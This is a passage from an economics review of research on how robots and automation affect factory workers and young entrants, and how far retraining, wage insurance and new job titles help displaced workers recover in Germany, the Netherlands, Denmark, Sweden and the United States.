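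More robots made factory workers more likely to be at the same plant 20 years later, but those who left found it harder to get work at another plant. Together, these effects meant that existing workers accounted for less than a fifth of the fall in manufacturing jobs. More than half of the fall came from young people not starting factory work when they otherwise would have.

Factory workers got essentially none of the extra service jobs, which went mostly to young people starting work and to people from other counties. In areas where robots spread faster, slightly fewer factory workers moved into services (−0.02), so they do not seem to have gained through vacancy chains either. The estimates for services are imprecise. The total of +0.72 has a standard error of 0.46, so the true figure could be close to zero.

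Some young people may have ended up better off than they would have been in a factory. Where robots spread faster, more of those under 30 had university degrees, fewer had completed apprenticeships, and their jobs involved less routine work.

### New work at the old plant

Three-quarters of the additional workers who stayed at their plants were in a different occupation by 2014. Their new occupations tended to pay better, involve less routine work and employ more graduates. These internal moves are the strongest evidence that existing workers can get the new tasks. Their employer already knew what they could do, and they did not have to outcompete outsiders for a job or move house.

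The records show that someone changed occupation, but not whether the job they moved into was newly created. Estimates of how much better workers' new occupations were than their old ones are also uncertain once the researchers allow for similarities between counties with the same industries.

Dauth and colleagues then followed 720,562 factory workers aged 22 to 44 in 1994. They compared workers in industries that added about 26 robots per 1,000 workers with workers in industries that added about 5.5. Over 20 years, those in the industries that added more robots spent 171 more days with their original employer, and 59% of that extra time was in a different occupation. From 1978 to 1994, before most of the robots arrived, workers in the same industries had not been more likely to stay with their employers, which makes it more likely that robots caused the change.

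The effect on earnings is less encouraging. As a percentage of one year's starting pay, workers with more robots earned 43% more at their original plant over the 20 years, 37% less at other factories and 15% less in services:

43% − 37% − 15% = −9%

The total is not clearly different from zero. Dauth and colleagues interpret these figures to mean that the workers who stayed gained and those who had to leave lost. But 171 days is 47% of a year, so the extra time at the plant is enough to explain the 43%. The calculation suggests that staying made up for most of what workers would otherwise have earned elsewhere, but it does not show that robots raised daily earnings for those who stayed.

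The effect on pay also varied widely between occupations. In the same comparison, machine operators lost about 41% of a year's pay over the 20 years, and processing and maintenance workers lost about half as much. Managers, engineers and scientists may have gained a little. Workers commonly found new work at their old plant, but those whose tasks the robots took over most directly still lost pay.

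*Robots and employment* (2020) found a similar pattern in Italy, where robots did not harm existing factory workers on average. These workers stayed longer with their original firms, and those who stayed earned somewhat more. New entrants to the labour force went to industries with fewer robots.

### Danish factories and their new technical staff

Danish firms seem to have made the change more by replacing staff. In *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, Humlum (2021) linked records of firms, workers and robots. He found that firms that bought robots produced more, laid off production workers and hired "tech workers" (engineers, researchers and skilled technicians). According to a lecture handout by Heckman (2023), the average firm's sales rose by 20% around the time it adopted robots, and its total wage bill rose by 8%, so wages fell by about 10% as a share of sales (1.08 ÷ 1.20 = 0.90).

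Humlum built a model of the whole economy in which workers can switch occupations when robots arrive, so a laid-off welder could become a technician. In the model, older production workers bear most of the losses, while younger ones gain from the option of moving into technical work later, with a long career still ahead in which to use the new skills. This result comes from a model, not a count of welders who became technicians, but it agrees with the Dutch finding that older workers lose more.

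### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because they follow different groups of workers. In the study by Athey and colleagues, Swedes whose workplaces had closed still earned 8% less after ten years, while Swedes in declining occupations lost 2% to 5% of their earnings over their careers. The lower figure is an average over everyone who had been in the occupation, including those who retired, moved early or kept their jobs. It shows that many workers can avoid job loss when an occupation shrinks slowly enough, not that job loss became less harmful.

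The German study of individuals left out everyone who was over 44 in 1994, and the main Swedish sample left out everyone who was over 36 in 1985. The Dutch study included older workers and found that they lost the most, so some of the difference between the German and Dutch results may also come from the German age limit.

The studies also differ in the technology they cover. The Dutch study measured spending on many kinds of automation, in shops and warehouses as well as factories. The German study covers only industrial robots, and most of the new service jobs it found came from robots in car manufacturing. Germany exports many cars, so cheaper production could bring in enough orders to create other work at the same plant and among its suppliers. A supermarket that installs self-service tills cannot expect a similar increase in foreign demand.

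Job protection probably helped German incumbents. Dismissing staff is costly there, and works councils, which represent employees within a firm, take part in decisions about reorganisation and can negotiate alternatives to layoffs. Dauth and colleagues compared areas with high and low union membership:

| Effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers, as a percentage of 1994 jobs | High union membership | Low union membership |
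|---|---|---|
| Factory workers still at the same plant | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Young people starting work in manufacturing | −0.13 | −0.42 |
| All manufacturing jobs | −0.26 | −0.75 |

Entry fell less in areas where unions were strong than where they were weak. The estimates are too rough to be conclusive, and the two groups of areas may differ in other ways, but they don't support the idea that unions protected incumbents at the expense of young people. West Coast longshoremen, by contrast, had protected themselves partly at the expense of men who would have joined later.

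Job protection cannot be the whole explanation, because Dutch permanent staff also have strong protection, and Dutch law requires works councils at firms with 50 or more employees. The larger losses at small Dutch firms suggest that firm size also matters, since a workshop with 15 workers may have no other post to fill, while a car plant with 5,000 nearly always does. Danish employers can dismiss staff fairly easily, which may help explain why they laid off production workers and hired technicians.

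Results from other countries do not fit a simple rule. Tiedtke (2025), in *Automation, Firm size and Skill Groups*, dated automation in Portugal by sudden rises in imports of automation equipment. After automating, small firms added jobs and large ones lost them, and the changes favoured manual workers with little schooling over scientists and engineers. This result and the Dutch finding about small firms can both be true, because Tiedtke measured the number of jobs while the Dutch study followed existing workers, who may leave even as a firm grows. *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (2022) found that robots slightly reduced job losses and slightly increased hiring, with larger effects in countries where labour costs were low or average.

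Training inside firms may also matter, though none of these studies measured it directly. Three-quarters of the German factory workers had completed vocational training, which probably made it easier to teach them a related trade. Dauth and colleagues found no sign that incumbent workers went to university to qualify for their new occupations, so they must have learned the work on the job or in shorter courses. Their employers had a reason to teach them, because the vacancy and the worker were already at the same plant.

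## Retraining programmes put to the test, 1982 to 2026

The German factories could retrain their own workers for jobs they needed to fill, but public programmes usually train people before any employer has agreed to hire them. Most evaluations of these programmes measure only earnings, though a programme can raise a worker's earnings without moving her into a growing occupation, or the reverse. A laid-off machinist who takes a welding course may earn more in an industry that is still shrinking. Another may move into home care, where employers are hiring, at half her old wage.

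### Two lotteries and a study of community colleges

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 paid for training through local agencies. Between 1987 and 1989, researchers at 16 of these agencies used a lottery to decide which of about 20,000 applicants could enter the programme. Bloom, Orr and colleagues reported in *The Benefits and Costs of JTPA Title II-A Programs* (1997) that, over the 30 months after the lottery, adult women who won a place earned roughly $1,200 more than those who lost, and adult men roughly $1,000 more. Winning a place did not raise young people's earnings.

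The lottery removed the problem of the dip in earnings before training, but it covered only the Act's programme for poor adults and young people, not the separate one for displaced workers. Someone who has never had steady work gives up little pay by spending months in a classroom, but a steelworker with 15 years' service could probably find another job within weeks and so gives up much more. A course that is worthwhile for the first person may therefore not be worthwhile for the steelworker.

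In *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (2005), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan linked earnings records in Washington State to college transcripts for people who had lost their jobs in the early 1990s. A full academic year of classes raised long-run earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. A year of technical, mathematical and scientific courses raised them by 14% for men and 29% for women, while other courses had little or no effect.

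These gains are worthwhile but small beside the losses. A man who earned $40,000 and lost a quarter of it, like the average worker in the same economists' Pennsylvania study, would be left with $30,000. A year of college would raise that to

$30,000 × 1.09 = $32,700

so he would recover $2,700 of the $10,000. A college course cannot replace his knowledge of his old employer, which, as *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* points out, is usually worth less to anyone else. The estimates also rest on statistical corrections and not a lottery, so the students may have been more determined than those who stayed away. And the transcripts record courses, not the jobs that followed.

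A second large lottery did include displaced workers. The Workforce Investment Act had replaced the 1982 Act in 1998, and from 2011 to 2013 the research firm Mathematica assigned about 35,000 people in 28 areas to one of three offers. One group could use job listings and other basic services, another could also see a counsellor, and the third could get money for training as well. Access to counsellors raised earnings, but access to training money brought no clear further gain over 30 months. However, many people without access to this money found courses anyway, so the lottery compared more training with somewhat less, rather than with none.

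### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It did not cover job losses from automation, but the people it served were much like factory workers displaced by machines. D'Amico and Schochet (2012), in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, describe them as older and less educated than other job seekers, with long service and fairly good pay in full-time jobs.

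Workers, their union or their employer petition the Department of Labor. If a department investigator agrees that the workers lost their jobs because of trade, each worker can get up to about two years of training, and weekly payments that continue after ordinary unemployment benefits run out. Two careful evaluations of this programme reached opposite conclusions.

The first study, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), could not use a lottery because the law entitled every eligible worker to help. The researchers instead matched participants in 26 states with other laid-off manufacturing workers from the same areas, using age, earlier pay, length of service, health, family circumstances and many other characteristics. They interviewed 2,054 participants and 1,796 comparison workers about four years after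 the job loss.

The programme certainly got people into classrooms. Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education or training, against 6 weeks for the comparison group, and 51% earned a credential, against 21%. Their earnings, in 2006 dollars, were much worse:

| Year after claiming unemployment benefits | Participants | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3,053 | $15,728 | −$12,674 |
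| Second | $9,574 | $22,561 | −$12,987 |
| Third | $13,548 | $20,999 | −$7,451 |
| Fourth | $15,917 | $19,189 | −$3,273 |

Over the four years, participants earned $37,133 less. Much of the early gap is unsurprising, since people in full-time courses cannot hold full-time jobs. But participants as a group had not caught up by the fourth year, and extra benefits did not make up the difference. Younger participants caught up from about the middle of the third year, while older ones were still behind at the end of the fourth.

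*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) followed about 300,000 displaced workers through 20 years of census earnings data. It made use of differences among the department's investigators, some of whom approved many more petitions than others, even within the same industry. Each case went to an investigator more or less by chance.

The method is easiest to see with invented numbers. One investigator approves 80% of petitions and another approves 60%. The workers whose cases went to the lenient one, counting both approvals and refusals, earn an average of $10,000 more over the next ten years. If the cases were otherwise alike, the additional 20% of approvals must account for the whole difference, so each approval was worth

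$10,000 ÷ 0.20 = $50,000

Hyman found about the same. Workers gave up roughly $10,000 in pay while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without the programme. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more.

### Why the two evaluations disagree

The first group of workers trained at a bad time. Many finished their courses during the recession that began in December 2007, whereas most of the comparison workers had found jobs before it. Among people who had claimed benefits in 2006 or later, both groups were looking for work in the slump, and Schochet and colleagues found no difference between them in earnings or employment by the fourth year. Four years is also a short time to judge training that often took one or two years.

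But neither point explains the largest losses. Participants in the first study were already about $25,000 behind after two years, mostly before the recession, whereas Hyman's workers gave up only about $10,000 while training. Hyman had to infer who took up the benefits, so his figure may include some people who never stopped looking for work. Even if the true figure were twice as large, it would still be about $5,000 below the first study's.

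The rest of the disagreement probably comes from who is in the comparison group. A laid-off worker who finds a job within a month does not need TAA. Many participants may have joined only after months of failed applications, and matching on age and earlier pay would not reveal that difference. More than 80% of participants had used up their ordinary unemployment benefits, against about 45% of the comparison group. When Schochet and colleagues compared only people who had used up those benefits, participants were more likely than non-participants to be working by the end of the fourth year and earned about the same.

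That second comparison probably makes the programme look better than it is. TAA gives people a reason to use up their ordinary unemployment benefits, because its payments begin when those end. Schochet and colleagues therefore treat the two results as a lower and an upper limit. Hyman's method avoids the problem, since how determined a worker is has no effect on which investigator handles the case. But it measures the effect of approval only in borderline cases, which a strict investigator would have rejected and a lenient one approved. Either investigator would approve workers whose plant had plainly moved to Mexico, and those workers might gain more or less than the borderline ones.

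Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) describes a 2011 study by Kara Reynolds and John Palatucci that found no overall improvement in employment for participants in trade adjustment assistance. Participants who trained were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to find work than those who did not, but they had chosen to train, which may explain some of the gap.

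### How the gains fade

Hyman's $50,000 is the total earnings gain. The yearly gain shrank, and after ten years workers who had been through the programme earned the same as those who hadn't. He thinks the skills went out of date. Most courses led to vocational qualifications that take less time than an ordinary college degree, and the gains faded only in states where training was short.

The gap can also close because the other workers catch up, even if the trainee has forgotten nothing. One of them might return to a skilled trade after three years in a warehouse. Either way, the course has brought some of the trainee's recovery forward but has not permanently raised his pay.

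The fading also makes it harder for the programme to recover its costs. D'Amico and Schochet calculated that, to benefit financially overall, participants would have to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the main comparison group from the fifth year until they retired. They would have to earn at least $757 a year more than the group that had used up its benefits. If any advantage disappears by the tenth year, it would have to be much larger while it lasted.

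### Did TAA move people into growing work?

Of the people who had taken occupational courses and were working in the fourth year, 37% were in the occupation they had trained for. The share was above half for those who trained as nurses or other healthcare practitioners, production workers, or drivers and others who move goods. It was about a third for those who trained for office work, healthcare support or repair. People working in the field they trained for earned about the same hourly wage as their matched comparison workers, a better result than for participants in general. However, people who find work in their field may also differ from other participants in other ways.

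Comparison workers were more likely to go back to production jobs, so TAA moved some people out of factory work, though it did not raise their pay within four years. Hyman found that in areas with higher unemployment, the programme raised workers' chances of changing industry by about 28 percentage points and of moving to another local labour market by 20 points. This is the best evidence that an American retraining programme has moved displaced workers towards better opportunities. But neither study recorded whether the jobs were newly created, so neither gives a capture rate.

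### Costs and gains when most workers never train

The average gain per trainee can greatly overstate how much a programme helps displaced workers as a group. According to D'Amico and Schochet, about half of the workers eligible for TAA received any significant help, and about half of those took training that the programme paid for, which is about 250 of every 1,000 eligible workers.

Hyman estimates that courses cost about $10,000 a year and extended benefits about $15,000 a year, for two years. The example below applies these costs and his estimate of a $50,000 gain to the 250 trainees, assuming that the gain already accounts for pay lost during the course and that nobody else benefits.

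| | Per trainee | Per eligible worker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra earnings over ten years | $50,000 | $12,500 |
| Cost of courses | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Extra income support | $30,000 | $7,500 |

Income support moves money from taxpayers to trainees, while the courses use up teachers' time and buildings. For society as a whole the gain is therefore

$12,500 − $5,000 = $7,500 per eligible worker

before any allowance for the fact that the costs come first. Taxpayers spend $12,500 and recover only part of it through taxes on the extra earnings. The real bill would be higher still, because many of the participants who did not train also received income support.

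If each of the 1,000 workers had lost $10,000 a year, each would have lost $100,000 over the decade. On these generous assumptions, the programme makes up an eighth of that loss on average, and none of it for three workers in four. The first evaluation's estimate implies that the programme instead added to workers' losses. Schochet and colleagues found no effect on eligible workers who stayed out of the programme, so the average loss per eligible worker was about half of $37,133, or some $18,600, over four years.

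Cost-benefit estimates differ just as widely. Hyman estimates an annual rate of return of between 0% and 9.1%, counting income support as a cost. The official study, *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, found a net loss to participants, to everyone else and to society as a whole. Equitable Growth puts the loss to society at $53,802 per participant.

Many displaced workers were not eligible for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Economists estimate that competition from China cost the United States up to 2 million jobs in the early and middle 2000s. From 2004 to 2006, according to Equitable Growth, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 of them entered training. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, and it now serves only workers whom the Department of Labor had already approved.

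### Sectoral programmes and their screening

The best results come from sectoral programmes, which train people for a specific industry with known openings and help them find a job in it. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed several that chose trainees by lottery. Earnings rose by between just over a tenth and about a third, and the gains lasted. They came largely from moving people into better-paid industries and occupations, not just from getting more of them into work.

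The programmes screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, then held a lottery among those who passed. Comparing winners with losers is fair because both groups passed the same tests, but it doesn't show how the training would affect people who failed them. If 200 of 1,000 applicants pass and the training raises earnings by 20% among those it trains, the result doesn't show whether it would help the other 800. The Bridgeport machine-shop course of the 1960s had the same limit. Screening may also be part of why the programmes work, since employers are more willing to hire from a school that sends them only good candidates.

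The trainees also do not closely resemble displaced workers. Most had low earnings, and many had never held a well-paid job for long. A technician's job at $35,000 is a large raise for someone who earned $20,000 in a shop, but a pay cut for a 52-year-old who earned $55,000 in a factory. The older worker would also take that cut after months without wages and have fewer years left to benefit. The method may well work for such people, but the lotteries have mostly tested it on others.

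### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. Under TAA, workers aged 50 or over could receive half of the gap for up to two years. Someone who had earned $40,000 and accepted a job at $32,000 would get

0.5 × ($40,000 − $32,000) = $4,000 a year

on top of the new wage. The worker did not have to train, which made this an alternative for people who might retire before a long course could pay off.

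Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, studied 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. Wage insurance becomes available at 50, and workers who lose their jobs at 49 and at 50 are much alike, so a sudden jump in outcomes at 50 should come from the insurance. But disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. The researchers therefore subtracted the jump they found among workers whose TAA petitions had failed and who could not get wage insurance.

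Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. The effect faded to nothing after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more in total, not counting the subsidy, than workers just too young to qualify. That is a gain of about a quarter over the younger group's $68,630, and it came mainly from returning to work sooner. The researchers estimate that the government's savings on unemployment benefits and extra tax revenue together exceeded what it paid out.

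The researchers found no sign that wage insurance led people to accept lower wages, even though the government made up part of the difference. They suggest that the insurance works partly by sparing people a long spell of unemployment, which can lead to worse offers. Most displaced workers changed industry, but those with wage insurance were no more likely to do so, or to move to another area, than those without it.

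The results apply to people who lost their jobs at about 50, and younger workers might respond differently. A much larger programme might also do less good than the estimate implies, because some of the insured would take vacancies that other job seekers would have filled. The rules also matter. A Canadian trial paid 75% of the gap but required people to find full-time work within 26 weeks, and its effects were modest. Of the insured Americans who found work again, more than 40% took more than 26 weeks.

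In *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, a study of workers in Virginia, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) concluded that wage insurance and training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. Wage insurance does not require workers to spend a year or two in a classroom.

### Training for people from automatable and AI-exposed jobs

Few evaluations have looked specifically at people whose old jobs could be automated. One that did, *Automation, Unemployment, and the Role of Labor Market Training* (Schmidpeter and Winter-Ebmer, 2021), found that unemployed people in Austria took longer to find work if they came from more automatable occupations, and that this disadvantage had grown over time. Training through the public employment service helped to offset it, although the jobs people found sooner may have been no less automatable than their old ones.

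In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about American trainees from 2012 to 2023. They used records from the Workforce Investment Act and its 2014 successor, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. Both programmes pay to train laid-off workers and people on low incomes.

The researchers measured AI exposure mainly with a 2018 score based on human raters' judgments of how well machine learning could do each task in an occupation. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were among the most exposed. The least exposed trainees included movers, packagers and industrial truck drivers, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). In the earlier years, the score mostly reflected routine mental work that ordinary software could also do.

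They matched each of 108,215 spells of training with a similar person who had received only help with job search. Both people had left the programme in the same year, came from the same broad occupational group and had a similar level of exposure. The matching did not use earlier earnings, yet the two groups had earned about the same before the programme, which is some evidence that they were alike.

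In the three quarters after training, people from the more exposed half of occupations earned about $1,470 (roughly 14%) more per quarter than the people they were matched with. Their gain was 25% smaller than that of people from less exposed occupations, who gained about $1,960.

People could also choose to train for an occupation that was itself highly exposed. An office clerk might learn data analysis, for example, instead of nursing. These trainees gained about $1,040 a quarter:

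$1,040 ÷ $1,470 ≈ 0.71

which is 29% less than the average trainee from an exposed occupation. That average includes some people who made the same choice, so the gap between the clerk who learned data analysis and the one who became a nurse is probably wider. It was still a gain over job search alone. Hyman and colleagues conclude that exposed workers mostly adapt by moving away from AI-exposed work and not by going deeper into it. But nobody assigned people to courses at random, and those who chose data analysis may have differed from those who chose nursing.

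In an estimated 25% to 40% of occupations, the average trainee moved to work that was both better paid and more exposed to AI. People leaving legal jobs, many of them paralegals, ranked highest, followed by those leaving computing and mathematics and those leaving the arts and media. The exposure score does not show whether AI will help with a job or replace the worker.

In a revision with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues report that the gain for people from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the rise mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to more courses that teach people to work with AI. In the first version, they attributed it to the unusually strong job market of those years, when employers had to consider applicants they would normally pass over.

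### How far to believe the gains

These effects are large for such a cheap programme. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, report that about 200,000 people a year receive training vouchers at a total cost of $500 million, or $2,500 each. The average trainee from an exposed occupation, gaining $1,470 a quarter, would earn that back in less than six months.

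The Workforce Investment Act lottery, by contrast, found no clear gain from access to training money. The results could both be right, because the lottery took place when jobs were scarce, while the matched study found its largest gains when employers badly needed staff. Matching may also have left some selection in place. Caseworkers decide who gets training, and they may favour people who seem likely to finish a course and find work. They can notice enthusiasm in an interview that does not appear in the records the researchers used.

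The main sample also includes only people with earnings in every quarter before and after the programme, so it leaves out anyone who trained and then found no work. The estimates barely changed when the researchers dropped this condition. A more basic limit is that only 35% of all trainees came through the programme for displaced workers, while about 57% came through the one for disadvantaged adults. Hardly any can have lost a job to generative AI, because employers had only begun to adopt it by 2023. The study shows that people from occupations now considered exposed could benefit from training in a good job market, but not what would happen if AI displaced many of them at once.

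Jacobs and Canedy examined about 23 million periods of participation in the same system and reached a gloomier conclusion. Only about 4.5% included formal training, while most people received job matching or careers advice. About 27% of participants returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues found that few trainees stayed in their old occupation, but the two findings are compatible because almost none of the people in Jacobs and Canedy's study had trained.

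More than three-quarters of the trainees in the 2026 study earned more afterwards, but they had started on roughly half the pay of the other participants, and some of them would have recovered anyway. Fewer moved to less routine work; 39% took jobs with fewer routine mental tasks, and 29% took jobs with fewer routine manual ones. Job-readiness training had the highest share of good outcomes, at 73%, followed by apprenticeships and courses designed for a particular employer, at 71% each, compared with 58% for people with no training. Jacobs and Canedy do not claim that the training caused the difference, since an apprentice already has an employer who has agreed to take her on.

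The clearest change was in the trainees' occupations. Before the programme, cashiers and customer service representatives were among the most common. Afterwards, 16.1% of trainees drove heavy trucks, 5.2% were registered nurses, 4.8% were practical nurses and 3.1% were medical assistants. Hospitals and clinics were hiring, so many of these trainees did move into fields that had jobs to fill. But driving and nursing are old occupations, and the records do not show whether the posts were newly created. The occupation figures are also uncertain, because only about 1.2% of all the records list a person's job both before and after the programme.

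## Who filled the jobs that replaced the lost ones

Retraining records show which jobs displaced workers took next, but seldom show whether those jobs were new. Some researchers therefore start with the new jobs and look at who holds them and what those people did before.

### Finding new job titles

The US Census Bureau asks people to describe their jobs in their own words. Its staff turn the answers into occupation codes using an index of job titles, and the bureau adds a title once enough people use it. "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered the index in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor and colleagues treated each added title as new work and looked for the people who wrote it on their forms.

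A program compared each person's answer with every index title under the same occupation code and gave each pair a similarity score. For surveys from 2011 to 2023, the score depended on how many short strings of letters they shared, so a misspelt "cyber security analist" would still match the right title. For the 1940 and 1950 censuses, it depended on how close they were in meaning. The researchers counted a job as new work only if the best match was a new title and its score reached 0.5, or 0.7 for the two censuses. They assumed that anyone with a weaker match was in older work.

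By this method, 18.3% of American workers held job titles introduced since 1970. In 1950, 7.2% held job titles introduced since 1930. The first figure covers nearly five decades and the second only two, so comparing them doesn't show that new work has become more common.

The count leaves out titles that appeared after the index was last revised in 2018. It also misses new tasks done under old job titles. For example, a bank clerk who now spends her days investigating suspicious online payments is counted as doing older work if she still gives her job title as "bank clerk".

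Technology also creates only part of new work. About a third of the workers in recent new job titles were in ones linked to technology, such as wind turbine erector. Most of the others were in jobs like conference planner or drama therapist, which probably arose more from changing incomes and tastes. The researchers had a language model sort the titles, and people who checked a sample agreed with it 95% of the time.

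### The people in new work

Workers under 30 were the most likely to hold a new title, and those aged 55 to 64 the least likely. Among people in the same detailed occupation, industry and county, those with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely than high school graduates to hold one. City residents, women and white people were also more likely to hold new titles than otherwise similar workers. The pattern was much the same in 1950, when college graduates were 1.3 points ahead of high school graduates.

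The Swedish workers who lost the most when their workplaces closed were mostly older, less educated and living outside the cities, nearly the opposite of the people in new work. If displaced American workers are similar, those who most need a new job are among the least likely to find one in new work.

Still, a gap of 2.9 points is moderate when 18.3% of all workers are in new work. Many people without degrees hold new job titles, but the titles are now in different fields. In 1940 and 1950, factory production and office support accounted for more than 40% of the new work done by people with less than four years of college. In the recent surveys they account for less than 25%, and health and personal services have each overtaken them. A machinist who lost his job in 1950 might have found new work in another factory, but a similar worker today is more likely to find it in a care home, usually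 for less pay.

### A pay premium that fades

People in new work earn about 17% more than people in older work, mostly because new job titles are more common in well-paid occupations. Within the same detailed occupation, the difference is under 3%. It falls to 1.8% when Autor and colleagues also compare people of similar age and schooling in the same industry and county.

The premium depends on how new the job title is. The table compares workers' earnings between 2011 and 2023 with those of similar workers in job titles that already existed in 1970. The figures are converted from logarithms.

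| Title introduced | All new work | Linked to technology | Other new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2018 | +4.8% | +9.6% | +3.1% |
| 1980 to 2000 | +1.6% | +4.0% | +0.9% |
| 1970 to 1980 | −0.8% | about 0 | −1.3% |

The researchers' explanation is that few people have the necessary skills at first, so employers pay extra for them, and the premium shrinks as more people learn them. The table cannot prove this because it compares titles of different ages at a single point in time, and the newest titles might be better jobs than the older ones ever were. However, the same pattern appears in both kinds of new work, which is easier to explain if the premium fades with age.

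If the premium does fade, timing matters a great deal to displaced workers. A 24-year-old who learns a new specialty in its first years earns the premium while it is high. A 45-year-old who loses his job ten years later and trains for the same specialty earns a smaller premium for the same effort, and has fewer years left to earn it.

### Moves into new work from 1940 to 1950

In the linked censuses, 7.2% of workers with older job titles in 1940 were in new work in 1950, compared with 19.0% of those already in new work in 1940. Some of the second group had kept the same job, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. In 1950, 4.9% of all workers held a title introduced after 1940, and workers who had been in new work in 1940 were 1.3 percentage points more likely to hold one than similar workers.

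The contrast between 19.0% and 7.2% makes new work look like a closed circle, but it was not. Overall, 7.5% of the linked workers were in new work in 1950, which implies that only about 250 in every 10,000 had been in it in 1940. The other 9,750 had been in older titles. The number in new work in 1950 was therefore roughly

0.190 × 250 + 0.072 × 9,750 ≈ 48 + 702 = 750

so about 94% of these people had come from older work. Someone already in new work had a much better chance of getting more of it, but there were so few such people that they filled hardly any of the places.

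These people had jobs in both census years, and possibly none of them were displaced, so the 7.2% is not a capture rate. The calculation also leaves out everyone who had no job in 1940, including people still at school.

During the Second World War, the US government paid for large factories in places that had not been major manufacturing centres. Autor and colleagues compared counties that received a plant worth at least $10 million with similar counties that received none. In 1940 the two groups had the same share of workers in new work. By 1950 the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with plants, and the difference was about twice as large in manufacturing. Nearly all of the extra new work was linked to technology.

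To find out whether newcomers had taken all of these jobs, the researchers followed people who were already working in the counties in 1940. Ten years later, these people were 0.4 points more likely to be in new work than similar workers from other counties. This figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, partly because some people had moved away by 1950, but together they suggest that local workers got much of the new work.

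The effect was small, about four extra people in new work for every 1,000 workers. Conditions were also unusually good, because the war had taken many young men out of the labour market just as factories needed staff. Even so, established workers could evidently learn new specialties when a nearby employer needed them, much as German factory workers later did when their plants brought in robots.

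### Entrants and incumbents when technology changes a job

Most new technology changes existing occupations rather than creating new job titles. Kogan and colleagues examined who gains from these changes by linking patents to the tax records of individual Americans.

The researchers first had the language model GPT-4 label each task in an official dictionary of occupations as routine or non-routine. They then identified breakthrough patents, the top tenth by a score that is high when a patent's text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. They measured how similar each breakthrough was to the tasks in each occupation. They classed a patent as labour-saving if it resembled an occupation's routine tasks, and as labour-augmenting if it resembled the non-routine ones, meaning that it helps people do the work.

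The same invention can help one occupation and threaten another. A patent for copying DNA was closest to the non-routine tasks of biochemists and to the routine tasks of laboratory technicians, so the method counts it as a help to biochemists and a threat to technicians. Patents for automatic payment at car parks were closest to the routine tasks of parking attendants.

The researchers first looked at whole occupations within industries, comparing median exposure to technology with high exposure (the 90th percentile). Over the next ten years, high exposure to labour-saving technology reduced an occupation's total pay by 4.6%, mostly because fewer people worked in it. High exposure to labour-augmenting technology raised total pay by 9.1%, almost entirely because more people worked in it. Average pay per person did not clearly change.

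Tax records that follow the same people from 1981 to 2016, even when they change employer or occupation, show that labour-augmenting inventions were followed by higher earnings for entrants but lower earnings for existing workers. Existing workers' earnings fell by less than they did after labour-saving inventions. An economist with only the averages above might miss this harm to existing workers.

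Some invented numbers show how the average can hide this. Suppose an occupation has 80 existing workers on $50,000. A new tool arrives, their pay falls to $49,000, and employers hire 20 entrants who already know the tool, at $54,000. Average pay is now

(80 × $49,000 + 20 × $54,000) ÷ 100 = $50,000

which is exactly what it was before. The occupation has grown by a quarter and its average pay has held up, yet every existing worker earns less.

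After labour-augmenting inventions, the losses were largest among older workers and those who earned more than others in the same job. Kogan and colleagues think these workers had been well paid for their skill with the previous technology and lost that advantage when the technology went out of date. This fits Braxton and Taska's finding that displaced workers lose more when employers in their old occupation have begun to ask for new computer skills.

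Labour-saving inventions affected workers much more evenly. Earnings fell in factories and offices, among workers with and without degrees, and by about the same amount at all ages. More than half of the average loss came from a higher risk of changing employer and taking a large pay cut at the same time. Many of the workers who did so had probably been laid off, though tax records do not show why people left their jobs.

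When an industry produced more of either kind of invention, its productivity rose, and so did the pay of workers whose tasks the inventions did not affect. A labour-saving invention can therefore help a firm's engineers, for example, while harming its clerks.

The study shows that knowing the previous technology is often no advantage, but it has two limits. It dates each technology by when a patent was issued, and firms may have begun using the invention earlier or much later, so the timing is rough. It also doesn't show how many of the people entering an occupation had lost jobs elsewhere. A displaced bookkeeper who learns the latest accounting software and moves into financial analysis could be one of the entrants whose pay rises.

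### Towns that lost factories to Chinese imports

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Between 2000 and 2007, its share of the American market for manufactured goods rose from 2.0% to 7.9%, and places that specialised in furniture, clothing, toys or electronics lost factory jobs. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened to these places and to the people in them, following individual workers in 43 states up to 2019. It comes closest to showing, for a whole local economy, who took the jobs that replaced the lost ones.

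In the working-paper version of the study, the researchers predicted a place's exposure from its mix of industries, as in the German study of robots, and from the growth of Chinese imports in each industry. They used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of that growth caused by changes in China.

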